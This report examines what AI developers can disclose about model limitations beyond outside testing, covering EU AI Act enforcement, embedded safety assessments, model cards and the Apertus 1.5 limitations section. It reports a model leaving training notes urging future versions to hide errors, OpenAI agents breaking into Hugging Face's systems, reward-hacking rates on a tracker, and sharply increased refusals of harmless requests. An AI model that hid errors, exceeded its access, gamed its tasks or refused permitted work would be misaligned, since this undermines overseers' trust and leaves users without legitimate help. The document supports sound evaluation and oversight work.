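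The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and states that xAI signed only the safety chapter. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed. Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act, and the Commission's *General FAQ* states that they must show this by other means. Those means need not include the same access for outsiders.

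The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (AICEP, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

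The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models.

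In November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). If a company's answers to a formal request are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model. The answers should show the Office how many outsiders each company has given access and what they could test. Little of this was public a year earlier, when Wan and colleagues found that only some of the 13 companies in their index let third parties assess models before release.

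## What does the developer know that outside testing cannot find?

The developer knows things about a model that no answer from the API contains, such as what went wrong in training or what millions of people have used it for. An outsider with the code, a public API, permission and enough money could test the model for months without learning these things from its answers.

### What a developer could still disclose

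Suppose that a chatbot never gives the dose of a medicine, however people ask. It may not know any doses, or the developer may have told it not to give them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that evaluators who can read the hidden instructions may be able to tell a lack of ability from a safety rule. A public statement of the model's intended behaviour would help everyone else in the same way. If the developer wanted the model to give standard doses, its failure to do so is a limitation. More queries can't settle whether it is one, because they don't show what the developer intended.

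Outsiders could repeat many of a developer's internal tests if they knew which ones to repeat. For example, a developer might check translated medicine labels in 40 languages and find that 95.5% are acceptable in each of 39 languages but only 35% in Wolof. It could truthfully publish an average of 94%. Anyone who saw the Wolof figure would spot the weakness at once, but without it an outsider would have to think of testing Wolof and then find someone to mark the answers.

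Unpublished results also affect how far a published score can be trusted. If a test score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs will average about 4.6 points above the model's true level. An outsider who reruns the test may find that the published score is too high, but won't know whether the developer picked a lucky run or used a different set-up. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely contains enough detail to show whether a company has softened or withheld its bad results.

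Developers also intervene during training, sometimes by mistake, and the finished weights carry the effects without recording the cause. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Someone testing the finished model might never see such a note, but knowing about the notes would give them good reason to check whether the model reliably reports its own mistakes.

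OpenAI has also disclosed that it accidentally graded some models' written reasoning, the text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. Such grading may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the text a poorer guide to the model's errors. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the research non-profit Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's evidence that no such damage had occurred and mostly agreed with its analysis. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains similar admissions, two of which the newsletter thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One is about grading pressure on written reasoning, and the other is about a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer wants.

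An incident log includes faults that have since been fixed. In the same report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, adds that the company revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons because of the gap. An outside tester could not have found the gap after it was repaired, and would probably have had to break the usage policy to notice it before then.

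A log would also show whether a known failure was the only one of its kind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general describes the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation, but nobody could have counted such incidents by querying the API.

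Records of real use can reveal failures that even the developer's own testers did not foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and later built new tests from those failures. A failure too rare for an outsider's tests to catch may also appear every day in the records of a popular service. But the records help only if somebody recognises the failure, and a person who receives a wrong dose, for example, may never complain.

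Finally, outsiders can detect that an API has changed, but they usually can't see what the provider changed. Suppose a provider halves the amount of reasoning a model may do on short questions. If a change log mentioned this, a hospital would know to recheck dose calculations, which take several steps. Without the log, the hospital would know at most that the answers had shifted, and would have to repeat all its tests to find out where.

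### Reasons for keeping it private

Some of this information is dangerous. A transcript of a biology test may describe particular pathogens, and a list of prompts that defeat a filter helps anyone who wants to get past it. Trade secrets are another concern. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which people worked out details of a model's architecture from the word probabilities it returned, and they warn that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Records of real use also contain private details that people have typed about their illnesses, marriages and employers.

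These are good reasons to withhold some items but poor ones to withhold others. A competitor learns very little from a statement of what a model should do, or from the date its hidden instructions changed. Knowing that a model mistranslates Wolof doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and the developer can publish the error rate without the transcripts. The trade-secret argument is also weaker for a developer that has published its training code, since competitors can already read much of how it built the model. The argument still has some force for the training data and for any fine-tuning recipe the developer left out of the repository.

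Privacy is the most serious obstacle to publishing records of real use, because removing names doesn't always hide who wrote something. A developer could instead publish counts, such as how many users reported a wrong translation in each language. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive for a company to share directly. An auditor would then have to trust the summary, which may leave out an unusual but important conversation.

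A company can still show evaluators information that it can't make public. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Charnock and colleagues list ways to limit the risk, including accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms, non-disclosure agreements and logs of every file an evaluator opens. They consider the staff time these measures require a real drawback.

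Charnock and colleagues argue that because companies often volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access may outweigh its drawbacks. This is weak evidence, since the companies set the limits of those assessments themselves and may judge a deeper one differently.

A much easier option is an attestation, a formal statement by the company about something the evaluator hasn't seen. OpenAI once attested to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An attestation like this reveals no secrets and takes hardly any time, but METR had to trust the statement without seeing the results.

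### Two scales of access

Two papers from January 2026 propose levels for how much an outside evaluator gets to see. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both, so where the papers agree, they do not count as two independent opinions.

Charnock and colleagues deal with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Their three access levels combine access to the model with information about it:

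- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is much more capable than the last.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capabilities or a release that depends on the evaluation's result.

The paper matches these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. It also divides the information into four types. The last column below shows how much of each type a public repository might contain.

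| Type of information | Minimal | Comprehensive | In public code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out, areas that fine-tuning covered, intended behaviour | Exact make-up of the data, filtering rules, a way to search the data | Perhaps the filtering rules |
| Deployment | Hidden instructions, tools and permissions | Design of the software that turns the model into an agent | Only if the provider runs the published code |
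| Internal evaluations | Statements about the tests, including conflicting results | Full reports and transcripts | The tests, but not the results |
| Safety measures | A list of measures, types of incident tracked, known weaknesses | Direct access to filters and safety training data | Perhaps some of the filters |

Code plus a public API seems to fall just short of AL1, the paper's level for black-box access, which begins before release and can include the model's raw reasoning or a version without safety training. Someone who can query only the commercial product is in a lower category, "no external access before deployment". A repository with a complete data pipeline would supply part of what the paper calls comprehensive disclosure, but not even the minimal information about internal evaluations.

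Members of the public do have one advantage, which is more time to test. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, compared with the 20 business days in the EU's code. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra and received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In so little time, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed. Users of the public API can take months, but by then other people are already relying on the model.

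Brundage and colleagues write more broadly about the safety and security of whole companies. Their scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describes how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and AAL-2, in the near term, for those closest to the frontier.

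Access to code and a public API does not reach AAL-1, because Brundage and colleagues define an audit as based on deep access to non-public information. They call assessments based on public products and information valuable but insufficient. That judgement is sensible for a company's claim that its model is safe from misuse, which depends heavily on filters, security and internal decisions. It would be too harsh for a test of whether a model can read Nigerian Fulfulde, which the Jev team carried out well without private information. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

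### What METR saw in confidence

Anthropic has shown METR unpublished versions of several reports in which it argues that its models pose little risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared drafts both with and without redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work. In a third review that May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research.

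In October 2026, METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's next risk report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, more than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

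Anthropic has since become less confident. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that its models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Outsiders who query a model can't tell whether the developer's internal tests are still informative.

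Redactions don't always hide something important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort and is very useful, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph matters.

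### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who receives documents depends on the company to choose the right ones. An assessor embedded in the company can, at least in principle, find a problem that nobody thought to mention.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. NPR called this the first partnership of its kind, but noted that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses and that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. METR also lists an independent assessment from October of how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic.

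OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" that same September. Later that month, OpenAI published four priorities and seven principles for assessors, including one that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI named the first four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

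| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), with a second assessment of monitoring still under discussion | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
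| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests and results, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models, for analysis on Goodfire's own software |

In the announcement, which ITPro quotes, OpenAI lists the internal resources that assessors may receive: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff. If a developer has published its source code, the public already has one of these resources.

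The assessors have only partial control over what they publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one pilot. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has editorial control of its report and takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

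Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has similar rights. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, and that Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. According to the terms quoted in thezvi, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but may not do so solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

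Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring program was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records and report it if it finds one. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The public would then know that something was missing, though not what. That would still be better than a pilot from the summer, in which METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

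Critics objected that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks talking to employees is important because they can point out what outsiders have overlooked.

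Former employees raised the same complaint. The newsletter thezvi quotes Mikita Balesni, who remembers outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. The newsletter welcomes the four assessments as a first step but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticises OpenAI's power to set different terms for each assessor. It notes that OpenAI itself described METR's assignment as narrower than METR's October proposal. METR had proposed that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

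OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

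The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the difference, because what an employee can see is a clear enough standard. But no law required OpenAI to offer this access, and the assessors will still see much more than any API customer, including training records that could expose interventions that leave no visible trace in a finished model.

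The assessors' independence is harder to judge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. METR takes no payment from them, but it has acknowledged that its free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than a third party's. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, so it is not desperate for OpenAI's approval.

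All four assessments cover safety and alignment. They may well uncover serious weaknesses, such as a model that hides its errors, but none is likely to show how well OpenAI's models translate medicine labels. The developer's unpublished test results and user complaints would be more useful for finding ordinary limitations, and no assessor is assigned to review those.

The first dispute over the new arrangements came within three weeks. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect such actions. Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits could prevent a definite finding.

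## When is an account of limitations authoritative?

An account of a model's limitations is authoritative if a reader can reasonably act on it without repeating the work behind it. A company that wants a model to translate medicine labels has to rely on an account that somebody else wrote. Unlike Apollo Research, which had staff inside OpenAI when it complained about its access, the company has nobody inside the developer, and it may not have months to test the model itself. Public code and a public API don't supply an authoritative account, and the 2023 transparency index scored access and documentation separately.

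### What gives an account authority

An account of limitations can be authoritative because its writer knows how the developer built the model. If a developer discloses that it left Wolof out of the training data, readers will expect bad translations of all kinds of Wolof text, from medicine labels to tax forms. A tester who has found 50 bad translations of labels can only guess how far the problem extends.

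The account also has to name the version of the model it describes. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, observe that developers rarely revise their documentation, even after major updates. A warning about a model's arithmetic could be out of date as soon as the provider gives the model a calculator.

Readers need to know the account's scope, meaning the tasks, languages and settings that its writer examined. "Few translation errors" is useless to a Wolof speaker, who can't tell whether Wolof was tested. "Errors in 2% of 3,000 French labels, no other language tested" is much better, mainly because it makes clear that Wolof wasn't.

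Finally, somebody should be answerable if the account is wrong. A developer might be fined or sued, and a researcher might have to retract a paper. Legal answerability is often weak for open-weight models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 223 had the Apache 2.0 licence and 63 the MIT licence, standard software licences that offer the work "as is", without a warranty.

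A developer's warning that its model "may make mistakes" has almost none of these properties. The developer knows the most about the model, but the warning contains none of that knowledge. It applies equally well to every version, every task and every competitor's model. Nobody can hold the developer to the warning, because nothing the model does could prove it false.

Outsiders can measure a model's error rate in a way that others can check. For example, the testers who reported the commercial model Jev's low score on a reading test in Nigerian Fulfulde named the version and published every response, so anyone can look for a mistake in the scoring. But they knew nothing about Jev's training.

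Leaderboards cover many models, usually in less detail. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents. One measures reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, two Anthropic models 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. With so few scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% could easily change with different ones, but the gap between either figure and 62.8% is far too large for that. A reader who sees only the ranking can't tell which gaps are large. The version tested also has to be the one people can use, which was not true of Meta's Llama 4 entry on LMArena.

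The value of a government evaluation depends on what the agency publishes, not on the agency's standing. CAISI published enough about its test of GLM-5.2 for outsiders to check much of it, though not the questions it kept secret. The Trump administration also runs a voluntary safety review of AI models. MacCarthy writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the public knows little about the review, except that it apparently excludes open-weight models. A review with unpublished results may improve a model before release, but it gives users no account of the model's limitations.

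| Account | Knowledge of how the model was built | Named version? | Stated scope? | Answerable if wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's "may make mistakes" | Extensive, but not shared | Rarely | No | No, since it can't be wrong |
| Jev's score in Nigerian Fulfulde | Almost none | Yes | Yes, one reading test | Yes, because anyone can rescore the answers |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Probably little | Yes | Partly, through its list of tests | Mainly through the company's reputation |
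| CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 | Only what the developer published | Yes | Yes | Politically, though some questions are secret |

### What model cards were supposed to say

A model card could in principle combine the developer's knowledge with a named version and a stated scope. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They were responding to cases in which people discovered a model's systematic errors only after it was in use. In one case, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her colleagues later showed that such systems had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for other groups.

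Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers release each model with a document of one or two pages. Their outline has no section called "limitations" but covers the subject in several others. Under intended use, the developer lists uses that are out of scope, such as analyzing texts of fewer than 100 tokens. The developer reports test results separately for each relevant group of people, and for combinations of groups, so that a good average can't hide a bad result. A final section of caveats covers what the developer did not test.

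Their sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs does all of this. It rules out using the program to judge emotions. It reports that when the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong more often for older men than for other groups. It notes that the test data did not record race or skin type, a known source of errors in such programs.

A second sample card, for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, shows why versions matter. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some of its users had already noticed. The developers had largely corrected this by the fifth version, so a warning without a version number would have been wrong about one of these versions.

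Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it, and that standard formats were unlikely to prevent misleading cards soon. They recommended using cards alongside other tools, including third-party audits.

### What developers wrote in them

Hugging Face adopted model cards as the standard documentation for models on its platform, but developers could leave out the parts on limitations. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed the 32,111 cards on the platform in October 2022. Developers had filled in the limitations section on 17.4% of them and the training section on 74.3%. Among the 100 most-downloaded models with cards, 39% had a completed limitations section.

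Many of these sections did not describe anything the model does badly. Liang and colleagues sorted their sentences by topic and found that 30.1% of the limitations sections discussed the data and 27.2% discussed the model itself, for example its maximum input length. The share of all cards with a limitations section about the model itself was therefore

0.174 × 0.272 ≈ 0.047

or fewer than one in 20. Disclaimers, such as a statement that a model is not for clinical diagnosis, appeared in 11.6% of the limitations sections overall but in 89.2% of those for the top 100 models. The developers of popular models were more likely to write about limitations, and much more likely to include legal-sounding cautions when they did. (The team used software that looked for keywords, so it may have missed limitations under unusual headings.)

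Lack of time is a poor reason to leave a model card empty. As an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Downloads of those models then rose moderately, so developers may benefit from writing cards. However, the employee presumably hadn't built the models, and an outsider can compile public information in a card but can't add what only the developer knows.

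More recent studies have found that many more models have cards, but the cards don't have much more substance. Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 models they examined, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. Many of those fields contained only general statements, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without the tests behind them or the conditions in which the safeguards fail. The amount of safety text in a card depended on which company wrote it and was almost unrelated to how often people downloaded the model. The study counted words about safety, so its figures don't show whether the 17.4% for limitations has improved.

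Mamirov and colleagues examined limitations in a smaller sample of 100 model cards. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth, while more than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. Someone comparing two models may therefore struggle to find matching passages, even if both developers were candid.

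A model card can only report tests that somebody has run. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models. They propose four approaches to evaluating open-weight models in proportion to their particular risks. They reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one met all four and most met none.

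Developers had not agreed to this standard, so missing it isn't evidence of bad faith. But the underlying problem is real, because anyone can train an open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Even if a card accurately reports how often the released version refuses, readers may learn little from it about the modified versions that other people will make.

### Apertus 1.5 and its known limitations

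Apertus 1.5 is a good test of whether documentation still matters when everything else is public. The project, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released two models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and copies of both from several stages of training. Its technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), still includes a section on known limitations.

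In one of the most useful entries, Xu and colleagues report that the models can reason in writing before they answer and can call tools such as a calculator, but can't do both together. An outsider who saw the combination fail 200 times would still wonder whether a better prompt would work. Xu and colleagues explain that none of the example conversations used in training combined the two, and that the later stage of training by reward included no tool use. The failures are therefore much more likely to come from a real inability than from a badly worded prompt.

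The entry also distinguishes the model from the software around it. When Apertus 1.5 was released, the programs that providers used to run it misread any tool call the model made while reasoning. A tester with only an API would have seen one symptom and found it very hard to discover that it had two causes.

Another entry explains why the larger model does worse than the smaller one on several image and audio tests, a result that would puzzle most testers. The larger model's training stopped before it had gone through the full mixture of images and audio. It had also inherited a learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights) that left it less room to adapt. Someone with the published training records might eventually work this out, but a reader of the report learns it right away.

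Some limitations were side effects that the developers knew about and accepted. Late in training, they adjusted the models towards answers that a judge preferred. This improved most image skills but lowered scores by about 17 points on drawing a box around a described object in a picture. The models still found the right object but drew the box too loosely.

The same part of training made the models much more cautious. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, and the larger model's from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues warn that a model could reasonably refuse some of these requests, so they present the figures as a trend rather than the true rate of excessive refusals. A tester could quickly measure the 81.5% but might not think to add that warning.

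The section also lists two things the developers did not evaluate: quality in the less common languages and tasks that need several rounds of tool use. The first generation of Apertus learned from text in more than 1,000 languages, but the examples that teach the new models to follow instructions and to reason come mostly from a few dozen. A company that plans to use Apertus in Wolof therefore knows that it will probably have to do its own testing. Querying the model would not have shown the company which tests the developers had skipped.

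Other entries mostly save outsiders some work. On a test of short factual questions, the smaller model gave false answers to 71.5% and the larger one to 59.6%, up from 54.0% for the previous large model. Anyone with the weights could have measured these rates, although it is unusually candid for a developer to admit that a new release got worse.

The developers' knowledge has limits too. The new models sometimes claim that another company created them, especially in less common languages. Xu and colleagues checked the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that would teach the models this. They suspect the cause is text by other AI models elsewhere in the training data, but they can't confirm it, even with access to everything.

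Users also found at least one fault before the developers did. They reported that Apertus 1.0's answers deteriorated in long conversations, particularly when they switched languages. None of the team's benchmarks had measured this, and the team has since added an automatic check for it.

The list of limitations is also incomplete. One audio test requires a model to classify vocal sounds into six kinds. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time, but the larger Apertus model scored 5.0%. The report includes this result in its chapter on evaluations but not in its section on limitations. A score so far below chance may reflect a problem with the form of the answers rather than the model's ability to recognize sounds, but someone who read only the section on limitations wouldn't know there was a problem.

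### Whose account deserves more trust?

Apertus 1.5 supports the view that the developer's account is indispensable. Only the developer can say with confidence what it left out of training, which trade-offs it accepted and what it didn't test, and most developers also have internal results they never publish. Chae and colleagues add the example of models trained on other models' outputs. Unless the developer discloses this, users can't tell whether a model's refusals of certain questions came from another company's system. Outsiders can also use a developer's list to decide where to look, since they can test only a tiny share of what a model might be asked.

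The opposing view is that developers have an interest in how their own products are described, so independent measurements deserve more trust. Companies compete for customers, and rivals can easily quote a frank list of faults. In the 2023 transparency index, developers demonstrated their models' capabilities far more often than their limitations. iAfrica reports that most public data on model safety still comes from the developers' own tests.

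How far to trust a developer depends on what it is saying. By Bayes' rule,

P(flaw | statement) = P(statement | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ P(statement)

Suppose that half of all models have a certain flaw. Developers of flawed models admit it 60% of the time, and developers of sound models report it by mistake 1% of the time. If a developer admits the flaw, the probability that the model has it rises from 50% to 0.30 ÷ 0.305, or about 98%. If the developer says nothing, the probability falls only to 0.20 ÷ 0.695, or about 29%. If every developer publishes the same warning, the probability stays at 50%.

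These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever developers have more reason to hide a flaw than to make one up. A specific admission of a flaw is good evidence, even from an interested party. A developer's silence about flaws is weak evidence that a model is sound, and a developer's claim to have fixed a problem needs confirmation from someone else.

Independent testers have interests as well. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it is releasing 12 benchmarks it developed with Nvidia. In its test of hidden malicious instructions, an open model from Nvidia was the most vulnerable, with an attack succeeding within 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. Readers should still know about the partnership, even though it evidently did not lead to a good score for Nvidia.

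Outsiders also make mistakes that a developer would be well placed to catch. Xu and colleagues were outsiders when they compared Apertus with EuroVLM, another open model, on questions about diagrams. EuroVLM scored 15.8%, but the scoring program accepted only the letter of an option, and 74.6% of EuroVLM's replies were written as sentences. When the team scored the same replies with a more tolerant program, EuroVLM got 64.3%. They published both figures, but a less careful tester might have reported that EuroVLM can hardly read a diagram.

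Developers and outsiders can therefore correct each other's accounts. Outsiders can find limitations that a developer overlooked or left out, as users of Apertus 1.0 did. Developers can point out that a tester used the wrong settings. Testers can also check their set-up against the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

When a developer's account of a model's limitations conflicts with an outsider's, a user should first find out whether the two describe the same thing. They may cover different versions of the model, or one party may have tested the weights and the other a hosted system with filters. Both can be right if the developer reported an average over many languages and the outsider tested only Wolof. A small difference may also be within the margins of error.

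If a real conflict remains, the account with published prompts and answers deserves more weight, because the user can check part of it. The best next step is usually a small test on the user's own material. If a pharmacist who speaks Wolof checks 200 translated labels and finds 60 wrong, the error rate is 30%, give or take about 6 points, which is enough to reject a claim of 2%, at least for those labels. Until someone has run such a test, it is sensible to act on the worse figure if an error could injure someone, and the more favourable figure is good enough for low-stakes uses such as birthday messages.

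### Bringing scattered results together

Users can compare accounts only if they can find them, and results are scattered across leaderboards, model cards, papers and company blogs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common record and presents a public tool that assembles it from existing databases. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

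Each score in the tool has a path with up to five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite index that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the part of it used, and the scoring rule. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" can trace this to its accuracy on the advanced questions of the MATH-500 benchmark, as listed by Artificial Analysis. The tool also matches the different names that sources use for the same model, which needs care because "GPT-4" could mean any of several dated versions, such as "gpt-4-0613".

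The tool then adds four kinds of information to help readers judge a score:

- whether the report gives the settings, such as the temperature and the prompt, that someone would need to repeat the test
- how complete the benchmark's documentation is
- whether the developer or a third party reported the score
- whether different reports used different set-ups or reached different scores.

So far, at least one of the basic settings has been missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path. Where developers and third parties had both reported the same result, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the fields for these settings and developers none. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the tool checks for.

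For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers had no second score to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences probably come from different settings rather than error or dishonesty, but nobody can tell which ones without knowing the settings.

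Evaluation Cards make it easier to see who measured what, but they can't replace a developer's account of limitations. They collect scores, so a weakness that no benchmark measures won't appear in them. They also can't show why a score is low. Reuel and colleagues ask developers for very little new information, because long forms have seldom been widely adopted. The only field reserved for voluntary disclosure records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained.

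### What the law requires developers to document

Legal duties can make developers answerable for what they write. The European Commission's *Article 53* page summarises the main duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

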